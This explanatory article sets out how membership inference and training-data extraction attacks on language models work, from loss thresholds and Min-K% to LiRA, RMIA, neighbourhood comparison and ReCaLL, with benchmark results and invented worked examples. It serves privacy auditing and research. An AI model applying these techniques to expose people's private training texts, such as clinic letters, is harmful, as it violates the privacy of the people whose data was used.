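# Membership inference and training-data reconstruction in language models: attacks, evidence and defences

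## What does it mean to ask whether a text was in a model's training data?

A membership inference attack uses a machine-learning model's outputs to judge whether a particular item was in the model's training data. For a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, the item is a text, such as a novel, a forum post or a medical letter. Researchers call a text that was in the training data a member, and any other text a non-member. A reconstruction attack recovers the content of training texts. Some people have legitimate reasons to run these attacks. A novelist may suspect that a company trained on her book without permission, and a researcher may want to know whether exam questions leaked into the training data and inflated a model's score. Most developers of leading models keep their training data to themselves, so the model is often the only evidence an outsider can examine.

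### Token probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, as Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, set out for next-word predictors. The product is minute for anything longer than a sentence, so researchers usually take logarithms and average them. The result is the loss:

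loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

where each p is the probability of a token given the text before it. A low loss means that the model finds the text predictable.

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic, "Thank you for moving my appointment, Tuesdays are hard since I started at the bakery." Before training on this letter, a model gives the last four words probabilities of 0.05, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.002 (the numbers are invented, and each word is treated as one token). After developers train the model on the letter, the probabilities rise to 0.06, 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. The average loss over those words falls from 2.83 to 2.20, and "bakery" accounts for nine-tenths of the fall.

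Training is meant to lower the loss on the training texts. At each step, the training program takes a batch of texts, computes the loss, and shifts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly to reduce it. The effect tends to show up in rare words. Song and Shmatikov compared the probabilities their models gave to words in training texts and in unseen texts, and found almost no difference for common words but a clear gap for less frequent ones. In a large modern model, training on a text once has a far smaller effect than in the bakery example. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured an average gain of 0.022 in log-probability per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable.

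A low loss on a text is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. Any competent model can predict "Thank you for moving my appointment", because thousands of people have written something similar. Training on a text also lowers the loss on similar texts outside the training data. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on other scientific papers lowered the loss on held-out papers by more than inclusion in the training data lowered the loss on the inserted papers.

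### One letter, four terms

Suppose a clinic for infectious diseases trained a model on its patients' letters to help staff draft replies. Someone who has a copy of one letter and wants to know whether the clinic used it in training has a membership inference problem. The answer is yes or no, and it reveals no new text because the attacker already has the letter.

Memorisation is a property of the model, whether or not anyone attacks it. The model has memorised the letter if it encodes that specific text, which shows when it gives the text a higher probability than general predictability can explain. General predictability can explain a high probability for "appointment" after "thank you for moving my", but not for "bakery" at the end of the sentence.

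In reconstruction, the attacker starts with none of the letter, or only part of it, and recovers its content by any means. Extraction is reconstruction by prompting the model until it outputs a memorised passage exactly or almost exactly. In *SoK*, a survey of formal privacy definitions, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) distinguish untargeted attacks, which take whatever training text comes out, from targeted attacks, which seek a particular secret, such as the four digits that follow "the PIN is". Typing the first half of the patient's letter in the hope that the model will mention the bakery is a targeted extraction.

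A correct guess about the patient does not by itself show reconstruction, because a model trained on medical textbooks may infer a disease from a prescription and be right about people whose records were never in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argued that no useful model can avoid revealing facts that hold for a whole population. They therefore asked what a model reveals about the people whose records it was trained on beyond what it reveals about anyone else.

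In practice, the two tasks can be combined. An extraction attacker who generates a million passages must still decide which are real training text and which the model made up, and a membership test can do that sorting. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) points out that a missed member then loses the attacker only one passage, while false alarms fill the results with made-up text.

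### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the yes-or-no question into an experiment with a coin, and much of the later literature builds on it. An equivalent version from Salem and colleagues runs like this:

1. A referee assembles training data with one place left open, and draws two more texts, A and B, at random from the same source.
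2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads text A fills the open place, on tails text B does.
3. The referee trains the model.
4. The attacker receives the model and text A, and guesses the coin.

Because the coin is fair and both texts come from the same source, an attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time on average, and any success beyond that must come from the model. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. This equals the share of members the attacker flags minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

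Small changes to the rules can spoil this. Suppose half of the clinic's post consists of one identical printed form, and the referee picks non-members only from letters absent from the training data. The form is almost certainly in the training data, so it almost never appears as a non-member. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the form appears identifies half the members with practically no false alarms, for an advantage of about one half, without using the model. The example adapts one from Salem and colleagues. Real evaluations can fail in a similar way when researchers gather members and non-members after the model has been trained and the two groups differ in date or topic. A matched comparison guards against this by running the same test on members and similar non-members, so that the groups differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

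The risk being measured also depends on who picks the text. A random draw measures the risk to an average patient, while letting the attacker choose measures the worst case. A sensible attacker will choose a letter so unlike the rest that the model would assign it a high probability only if it had been trained on it.

Playing the game literally requires training one model per coin flip, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) calls "often impractical". Banaei and colleagues instead flipped many coins for a single training run. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 50 billion tokens, with some of the official data replaced. To choose the replacements, they formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert. The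 institute's released run used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so it provided a version of the model trained without them.

### What the attacker can see

The game leaves open what "receives the model" means. For a language model there are three common cases.

| Access | What it allows against the patient's letter | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compute every token's probability, inspect the model's internal activity, train it further | A model that anyone can download |
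| Token probabilities | Compute the letter's loss | A service that returns probabilities for the text a user submits |
| Text replies only | Prompt with part of the letter and compare the reply with the rest | An ordinary chat product |

Security researchers speak of white-box access when the attacker has the weights, black-box access when the attacker can only send queries, and grey-box access for anything in between. These labels are used loosely. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, complain that some studies claim a black-box setting while relying on grey-box knowledge, which in their scheme can include a portion of the training data. "Black box" also covers both the second and third rows of the table, although an attacker without token probabilities cannot compute a loss. A service may also cap the number of queries.

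An attacker may also have a reference model, a comparable model used to estimate how likely the letter would be if nobody had trained on it. Banaei and colleagues rank four situations: no reference; an earlier published version of the target model, saved before the training stage in question; a model that the attacker retrains from the published recipe; and an otherwise identical model trained without the text, which no real attacker has. An outsider attacking the clinic's private model has neither the recipe nor the other letters and would have to use some general-purpose model.

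### Scoring an attack

Most attacks give each text a score, and the attacker flags every text above some threshold as a member of the training data. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate, which is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members flagged.

AUC ("area under the curve") summarises an attack's performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports values below 0.7 for a strong attack on pretrained models in practical settings.

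Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is a misleading measure of a membership inference attack. They imagine one attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but the first violates some people's privacy while the second is practically useless. They also tested an attack on an image classifier that labels images with low loss as members. It was 60% accurate on a set split evenly between members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the same attack identified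 no members.

A patient or judge deciding how far to believe a particular flag needs to know the attack's precision, the share of flagged texts that really are members. Precision depends on how common members are among the texts tested, as well as on the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose an investigator tests 500,000 letters, of which 1 in 500 is a member, with an attack that catches 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The attack flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 4,990 of the 499,000 non-members, so about 1 in 50 flags is correct.

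Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the general formula:

precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the two rates and γ is the number of non-members per member, which is 499 in the example. If half of the letters were members, γ would be 1 and 91% of the letters flagged by the same attack would be members. For even half of the flags to be correct at 1 member in 500, the investigator would need to keep the false-positive rate to about 0.02% while still catching as many members. Jayaraman and colleagues consider the case with few members the realistic one. They give the example of an epidemic, where the members are a hospital's patients and the candidates are everyone else in the city. Banaei and colleagues calculated the precision of their attack with the best possible reference model. It was 0.8% when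 0.2% of candidates were members and the false-positive rate was 1%.

An investigator who has other reasons to suspect that a text was in the training data starts with higher odds of membership. In the invented example, a flag multiplies those odds by ten, whatever they were before.

### From pooled DNA to text models

The question came to machine learning from genetics. Medical studies used to publish how common each genetic variant was among their participants, partly in the belief that these totals hid the individuals. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that individuals could still be detected. At each of many thousands of positions in the genome, the researchers checked whether a person's variant was closer to its frequency in the mixture or to its frequency in a reference population of similar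 ancestry. A single position provides almost no evidence, but the sum over all of them was decisive. In laboratory mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people, the researchers identified every contributor with no false positives, and the method could detect someone who supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA. The reference population served the same purpose as a reference model in membership tests for text. In two-person mixtures, the test also flagged close relatives of the contributors, and membership tests for text have a similar weakness.

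Shokri and colleagues brought the attack to machine-learning models, including classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's cloud services. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using training data they chose themselves, and then trained another classifier to tell members from non-members by a model's outputs. One target predicted a patient's main procedure from Texas hospital-discharge records, which list diagnoses, causes of injury and treatments. For half of the 100 procedures, the attack's precision was above 0.7, but half the records in the test sets were members. If only 1 record in 500 were a member, an attack with a precision of 0.7 on a half-member set would be right about fewer than 1 in 200 of the records it flagged as members.

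Membership inference can cause harm even though the attacker must already hold the record to test it, because membership can reveal what the people in a collection have in common. Suppose a patient's letter mentions a bakery but no illness. If every letter in the training data came from people under treatment for one infection, proof that this letter was included reveals that the patient was being treated for it. Shokri and colleagues make this point about clinical records used to train a model for a particular disease. Membership in a broad scrape of the web reveals much less about a person and matters more as evidence that a company used the text.

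Song and Shmatikov designed one of the early attacks on text models as an audit, for people who wanted to check whether a company had trained on their messages. The auditor saw only the model's ranking of candidate words, not their probabilities, and judged whether a person's writing as a whole had gone into training. Against small models trained on a few hundred people's text, the audit separated members from non-members perfectly when the ranking covered the full vocabulary. These models were not badly overfitted, since they predicted new text almost as accurately as their training text. This fits Yeom and colleagues' theoretical result that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. When the auditor could see only the top 50 words, performance on the models of Reddit comments and film dialogue fell to near chance. Performance also weakened as the training data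 grew to 10,000 people, and Song and Shmatikov expected the method to fail for models trained on text from tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

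## How do token probabilities give a training text away?

Song and Shmatikov's audit relied on a ranking of candidate words, but most later attacks on language models use the probabilities themselves. These attacks differ mainly in how they correct for texts that are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them.

### A threshold on the loss

The simplest attack computes a text's loss and flags the text as a member if the loss falls below a chosen threshold. Yeom and colleagues worked out what an attacker can gain from a low loss by analysing a randomised version of the attack. Suppose that the loss can never exceed some ceiling B. For each text, the attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. The share of non-members that receive the answer "non-member" is then their average loss divided by B, and the same holds for members. Subtracting one share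 from the other gives the attacker's advantage:

advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B

The quantity in brackets is the generalisation gap, a standard measure of overfitting. A badly overfitted model has a wide gap and is easy to attack, but the gap may be tiny for a large language model that has seen each text once. Banaei and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.022 per token. With a gap of that size and an assumed ceiling of 5, the advantage would be 0.0044, so the attacker would flag members at a rate only 0.44 percentage points higher than non-members. A well-chosen threshold can do better than this randomised rule, but it relies on the same small difference.

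The attacker also has to choose the threshold. An attacker who knows the model's average loss on its training data can use that. Jayaraman and colleagues instead select a threshold that meets a stated goal, such as a false-positive rate of 1%, but this is not always possible. On one benchmark of shopping records, the loss attack could not achieve a false-positive rate below 10%, because too many non-members also had very low losses.

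Language models can also give a high likelihood to stock phrases and repetitive text that they haven't memorised. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which describes an attempt to recover training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, reports that picking out memorised samples by likelihood alone had poor precision, because GPT-2 gave many samples a high likelihood for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

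### Dividing by compressed length

One cheap correction in the GPT-2 work uses zlib, a common compression program. Zlib shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with pointers to their earlier occurrence, so a repetitive text shrinks a great deal. The researchers divided the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, by the number of bits in the compressed text. Banaei and colleagues use a variant with the total log-probability:

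zlib score = [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)] / compressed length

The score is negative, and a value closer to zero counts as stronger evidence of membership. In an invented example, two texts are each 1,000 bytes long. One repeats "ha ha ha" throughout, and the model gives it a total log-probability of −20. The other is a paragraph from a memoir, with a total of −300. The loss attack would rank the repetitive text far above the memoir. But zlib compresses the repetitive text to about 20 bytes and the memoir to about 550. Dividing the log-probabilities by these sizes gives scores of −1 and −0.55, which ranks the memoir higher.

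Zlib compresses a text using only patterns within that text, so the correction accounts for internal repetition but misses phrases that are common elsewhere. For example, "Thank you for your patience" appears in countless letters, but zlib can't shorten it in a letter that uses it only once.

An average over a whole text can also hide a short memorised passage, because the ordinary prose around it may keep the average loss high. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", which studied GPT-2, therefore also measured perplexity in a window that slid along the text.

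### Scoring only the least likely tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed ignoring the easy tokens altogether. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a training text is less likely to contain such outliers. Their attack, Min-K%, takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

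Min-K% = (1/E) × [sum of log p over the K% least likely tokens]

where E is the number of tokens selected. A higher value, closer to zero, suggests membership. Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on one model and settled on 20.

The table applies the method to three ten-word sentences. The log-probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token. With K set to 20, Min-K% averages the two lowest values in each row.

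| Sentence | In the training data? | Log-probability of each word | Loss | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for your patience while we repaired the kiln. | No | −2.0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6, −0.9, −0.1, −5.0, −0.4, −7.1 | 1.70 | −6.05 |
| My sister keeps two grey geese behind the old chapel. | Yes | −2.6, −2.4, −2.7, −2.2, −2.8, −2.9, −2.3, −0.4, −1.9, −2.8 | 2.30 | −2.85 |
| Thank you for your patience while we look into this. | No | −2.0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6, −0.9, −0.1, −1.2, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.60 | −1.60 |

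The kiln sentence has a lower loss than the geese sentence, so a loss attack would wrongly rank it as the more likely member. The seven predictable words in its stock opening outweigh the unlikely words "repaired" and "kiln". Dividing by compressed length would not help, since the sentences are about equally long and contain little repetition. Min-K% ranks the two sentences correctly because it ignores the opening, and no word in the geese sentence is as unlikely as "kiln".

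Min-K% also fails on the last sentence, scoring it above the real member. The sentence consists entirely of stock phrasing, so even its least likely words are fairly probable. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data.

Shi and colleagues tested their method, Min-K%, on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia pages about events. Its members are 394 pages from before 2017, which the tested models had probably seen, and its non-members are 394 pages from after the start of 2023, too late for those models to have trained on. Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss. But old and new pages report different events, so a score can do well on WikiMIA by detecting a page's age.

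Min-K%++ adjusts for how predictable each position in the text is. Before averaging, it converts every log-probability into a standardised score:

(log p − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean log-probability of all possible next tokens at that position, weighted by their probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation. A log-probability of −3 is above average where the model spreads its predictions over many tokens and μ is −4, but well below average where it concentrates them on a few and μ is −0.5. The word "you" is very likely after "Thank", but its log-probability is close to μ, so it now has little effect on the score.

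The correction requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 do not provide, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* notes. A newer variant, *Gap-K%* (2026), measures how much less probable the actual token is than the model's first choice, using windows of three or six tokens.

### Why these scores mostly measure difficulty

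A text's loss under the target model depends on how hard the text would have been for a model that had never trained on it, and on how much training on it reduced the loss. The kiln and geese sentences differ in loss by 0.6 per token, while a single exposure in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues reduced loss by 0.022 on average. When an attacker ranks thousands of texts by loss, differences in difficulty therefore mostly determine the order. Compressed length and Min-K% adjust for some of what makes a text easy, but they don't estimate what the text's loss would have been if the model had not trained on it.

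Banaei and colleagues tested this directly on their difficulty-matched pairs. On the 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model and inserted once, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.519, the zlib score 0.517 and Min-K% 0.527. All three are slightly better than guessing, and the sample is large enough to show that several of the differences are real, but none of the scores would be useful in practice. On less carefully matched data, such scores therefore probably detect mostly difficulty.

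A failed part of their experiment shows this even more clearly. For 278 pairs of scientific papers, they inserted one paper as LaTeX, the code used to typeset equations, and scored its partner as text taken from a PDF. The control model had trained on neither version in that stage, but it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, so the score reflected only the format. When they compared papers in the same format, using the pairs for which they had both versions, the AUC fell to 0.47 or 0.48.

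Min-K%++ did somewhat better on the 4,832 matched pairs, scoring 0.559. To find out why, Banaei and colleagues averaged log p − μ over all tokens, without selecting the least likely ones or dividing by σ. This scored 0.566, which suggests that the adjustment at each position matters more than the choice of tokens, but the margins of error overlap, so the evidence is not conclusive. They also note that Min-K% scored higher than Min-K%++ on another benchmark, OLMo-Detect (0.66 against 0.56), where the texts were matched for quality, date and vocabulary but not for difficulty.

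### Comparing with a reference model

A reference model provides the missing estimate of difficulty. The attacker computes the text's loss under both models and subtracts:

reference ratio = loss under the reference model − loss under the target model

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the text's two probabilities, divided by the number of tokens, which explains the name. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) expresses the same comparison as a ratio of perplexities.

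Suppose a reference model gives the kiln sentence a loss of 1.71, the geese sentence 2.45, and the sentence about looking into a problem 0.60. The ratios are then 0.01, 0.15 and 0. Only the geese sentence stands out, although it has the highest loss of the three under the target model. The stock phrases no longer affect the comparison because both models assign them high probability.

The method needs a suitable reference model. The GPT-2 researchers considered a model trained on separate data, which would be unlikely to have memorised the same rare texts. They also suggested a much smaller model trained on the same data, which they assumed would have less capacity to memorise. But a smaller model is worse at predicting text in general, so the ratio also rises for any text that only a more capable model can predict well. Shi and colleagues tried smaller models as references on WikiMIA, such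 as Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for the 65-billion-parameter one. The average AUC was 0.66, no better than the plain loss.

The matched pairs of Banaei and colleagues show how much depends on the reference:

| Score | Reference model | AUC on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 |
| Min-K%++ | None | 0.559 |
| Reference ratio | Published version from before the final training stage | 0.603 |
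| Reference ratio | Separate run of the same recipe and data, in another order | 0.745 |
| Reference ratio | Run identical except for the inserted documents | 0.767 |

The published version is a weak reference because the ratio also reflects everything else the target learned in its final stage. A separate training run removes most of this problem, but the one used here was the developer's own, with exactly the same mixture of data. An outsider who had to reconstruct the mixture from a published description would probably do worse.

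Training on a set of papers also lowers the model's loss on similar held-out papers, and even a very close reference model does not correct for this. The ratio therefore wrongly flags some held-out papers as training data, unless the attacker sets the threshold using comparable non-members.

Another weakness is that the ratio treats an average over 50 tokens as being as trustworthy as an average over 5,000. Banaei and colleagues therefore tested a standardised ratio, which divides the average difference per token by its standard error:

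standardised ratio = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of tokens)

The researchers reduced the number of tokens in the formula because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar differences. With the best reference, the AUC barely changed, but the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 3.8% to 8.8%. When they applied one threshold to all documents, the gain was mostly among long ones, because these have smaller standard errors. Of the 427 members the attack identified, 399 were scientific papers.

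### LiRA: many models with and without the text

A single reference model gives one estimate of a text's normal loss, with no indication of how much that loss varies from one training run to another. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, measures the variation by training many models. Hayes and colleagues, who applied it to language models, proceeded as follows:

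1. They gathered a pool of texts twice as large as the intended training set.
2. They trained each reference model on a different random half of the pool. Any given text was therefore in the training data of about half the models.
3. For a text under test, they computed the loss under every reference model.
4. They fitted one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the losses from models that had trained on the text, and another to the losses from models that had not.
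5. They computed the text's loss under the target model and compared the height of the two curves at that point:

LiRA score = p_in(target's loss) / p_out(target's loss)

A score above 1 favours membership. Suppose models trained on a text have an average loss of 2.70 on it, the others average 2.80, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target's loss is 2.72, the score is about 3.3, and the odds of membership are multiplied by that amount if the curves are accurate.

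For another text with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.2, the same loss of 2.72 gives a score of only 1.08. Losses on this text vary so much between training runs that a reading of 2.72 is almost as likely without the text as with it. When the two standard deviations are equal, the calculation reduces to a short formula:

log score = (mean_out − mean_in) / s² × (midpoint of the two means − target's loss)

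The midpoint adjusts for the difficulty of the text, and dividing by the variance, s², adjusts for how much the text's loss varies. A threshold on the raw loss makes neither adjustment, and a reference ratio adjusts only for difficulty.

LiRA's weakness is that it requires training many reference models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for their study and settled on 128 references per attack. Going from 8 to 64 references improved the AUC by a relative 7.6%, while going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. The same models can be used to test every text in the pool, but testing a text from outside the pool would require training new models on it. Real attackers also rarely have the developer's data or training budget.

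In the offline version of LiRA, the attacker trains reference models only on data that excludes the text under test, then measures how unusual the target model's loss on that text would be among theirs. Banaei and colleagues point out that offline LiRA ranks texts exactly as the reference ratio does when it uses a single reference model and assumes the same variance for every text.

LiRA's performance also depends on which quantity goes into the curves. Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a model with 140 million parameters, with members and non-members chosen at random from the same pool of web text. The AUC was 0.678 with the loss and 0.576 with the average of the model's logits, the raw token scores that it converts to probabilities.

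### RMIA: fewer models, more comparison texts

RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, gets by with fewer reference models because it also compares the text with other texts. The attacker first computes how much more probable the text x is under the target than under the average reference model:

α(x) = probability of x under the target / average probability of x under the reference models

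The attacker then computes the same ratio for a large set of comparison texts. The RMIA score is the share of comparison texts z for which

α(x) / α(z) ≥ γ

where γ is a threshold the attacker sets, often 1. If α is higher for the patient's letter than for 9,300 of 10,000 comparison letters, the letter scores 0.93. Suppose the target is simply a better model than the references and finds all letters somewhat more probable. That raises α for the comparison letters too, so the patient's letter does not stand out merely because the target is better.

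In the tests by Hayes and colleagues on the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA did better than RMIA when the attacker had one or two reference models. With 4, RMIA led, with an AUC of 0.643 against 0.594 for LiRA. The two attacks were about level with 16, and LiRA led with 64, at 0.678 against 0.658. The advantage of RMIA therefore covers a fairly narrow range. In a separate offline comparison on a smaller model, with an average of 64 reference models for each text, RMIA beat LiRA.

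The number of comparison texts limits how low a false-positive rate an attacker can reach. With 10,000 of them, the score moves in steps of one ten-thousandth, and many texts can share the top value. An attacker who wants a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs at least 100,000 comparison texts. Hayes and colleagues found that a larger set improved detection at very low false-positive rates, but LiRA still did better at those rates when it had enough models.

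### Loss across a passage, attention and gradients

Few attackers can train a good reference model, so researchers have looked for further signals in the target model. Some attacks compare a text with altered copies of it. Others use the order of the token losses, which is lost when the losses are averaged. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) examines how the loss changes across a passage. An unseen text often becomes easier to predict as it goes on, because the opening introduces names and topics that recur later. If the model predicts an unusual surname at its first appearance, before anything in the passage has hinted at it, memorisation is a more plausible explanation than if the model predicts it at its fifth.

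*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention patterns. Each layer of a modern language model has several attention heads, which assign weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The researchers expected these weights to be more concentrated, and to change more consistently from layer to layer, when the model processes a training text. For each head, they measure how similar the pattern of weights is to the pattern in the next layer, and how far the centre of attention moves. They also measure how the weights change when they drop words, replace words or put unrelated text in front. A small neural network then combines these measurements into a single score.

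The attack requires the model's weights and a labelled set of known members and non-members to train the small network. It reached an AUC of 0.996 on 32-token passages from WikiMIA with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. However, WikiMIA separates members from non-members by date, so a classifier trained on its labels can learn differences between old and new pages.

Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, a benchmark that takes members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, a public collection of text. On the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile, their attention-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.71 for general web pages and 1.00 for computer code. Plain perplexity already reached 0.88 on code, so much of the separation there did not depend on attention. The improvement on web pages, where perplexity reached only 0.54, is more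 interesting, although it too comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples from the benchmark. Zaree and colleagues are also inconsistent about how altering a text affects attention, since they expect a larger shift for members in one place and for non-members in another. The classifier can use a difference in either direction, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) changes the model slightly and measures how it responds. Training normally moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a text. G-Drift takes one small step in the opposite direction, as if to make the model forget the text. The attacker records three numbers before and after the step: the loss, the logit of the correct answer, and the position of the model's internal state along a randomly chosen direction. A seventh number measures how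 far the internal state moved in total. The attacker trains logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on labelled examples to combine the seven numbers. As with AttenMIA, the attacker needs the weights.

On question-and-answer pairs based on WikiMIA, G-Drift had an AUC of 0.96 with a LLaMA model of about a billion parameters. Ranjan and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on the members to make it memorise them. The non-members were either facts about later events or questions with wrong answers, and a model that can answer a question correctly will give a wrong answer low probability whether or not it trained on that pair. The gradient step contributed little, as leaving out all four measurements that depend on it lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950.

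## What can altered inputs and text-only replies reveal?

G-Drift needs the model's weights. An attacker without them can instead reword the text or put other text in front of it. If the service also returns no probabilities, the attacker has only the words of the model's replies.

### Swapping words

Neighbourhood comparison, which Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, needs no reference model. The attacker makes near-copies of the text, called neighbours, and computes:

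neighbourhood score = loss on the text − average loss on its neighbours

A strongly negative score suggests membership. For example, "My sister keeps two grey ducks behind the old chapel" is about as plausible as the same sentence with "geese" instead of "ducks". If the model assigns a much higher probability to the "geese" version, it may have memorised that version.

The method works only if the neighbours are as natural as the original. Mattern and colleagues chose the replacement words with BERT, an older language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. If they had hidden the last word of "The movie was great", BERT might have proposed "bad". Instead, they left the word in place and randomly deleted most of the numbers that represent it inside BERT, which preserved some of its meaning. They kept the 100 most suitable neighbours, each with one word changed.

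To test the attack, they fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on half of each of three collections and used the other halves as non-members. The table gives the share of members the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attack | News summaries | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 8.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Reference model trained on more text from the same collection | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

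An attack using a reference model trained on other news text, which a real attacker could more easily obtain, identified at most 4.9% of the news members. The neighbour-based attack's rate on news fell to 3.0% when it used 5 neighbours instead of 100.

The score can mislead when a text is more natural than its neighbours for reasons other than membership. Any competent model gives "last but not least" a higher probability than "last but not smallest". Text written by a language model poses a similar problem, because such models tend to produce high-probability words. Mattern and colleagues note that DetectGPT, a tool for spotting machine-written text, makes much the same comparison as their attack. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption*, found that existing attacks can rate AI-generated texts as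 more likely to be members than real training texts, even when a different model wrote them.

Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, conjectured that a classifier's confidence peaks around its training examples. For each image, they found a small change that made the classifier choose another label, then added up the shifts in confidence along the path from the original image to the altered one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this gave an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for a method that measured only the size of the change. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) gives this as one reason why attacks that use only a classifier's labels may be hard to adapt to language.

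### Placing other text in front

ReCaLL leaves the candidate text unchanged and puts known non-members in front of it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *ReCaLL*, define the score as:

ReCaLL = average log-probability of the text after the prefix / average log-probability of the text alone

Both log-probabilities are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the text less probable. If the average log-probability falls from −2.0 to −2.4, the score is 1.2. Xie and colleagues expect higher scores for members. They suggest that an unfamiliar prefix affects a model somewhat as further training on it would, and lowers the probability of memorised text more than that of other text. They acknowledge that they have little theory to support this.

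On WikiMIA, ReCaLL had an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.91 across six models, while Min-K%++ reached about 0.75. On a version of MIMIR that keeps members and non-members very similar, ReCaLL's average AUC was only 0.53 to 0.57 for Pythia models of various sizes. Neighbourhood comparison did no better there, at 0.52 to 0.54.

The large difference between the benchmarks suggests another explanation. WikiMIA splits its texts by date, and Xie and colleagues took their prefixes from its recent pages. These prefixes may help the model predict other recent pages more than old ones. The ratio would then measure how little a text resembles the prefix, whether or not the model had trained on it.

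*Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, by Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment that fits this explanation. When they used 12 members as the prefix, the average AUC on WikiMIA's shortest passages fell to 0.24. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the score usually ranked non-members above members, as expected if old pages now resembled the prefix and new ones did not.

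Kim and colleagues also developed a version, EM-MIA, that needs no known non-members. It starts with rough membership guesses from another attack, then tries every candidate text as a prefix for all the others. If a prefix separates the presumed members from the presumed non-members well, EM-MIA rates that text as more likely to be a non-member. It then repeats the procedure with the updated guesses. EM-MIA scored above 0.96 on WikiMIA for every model tested.

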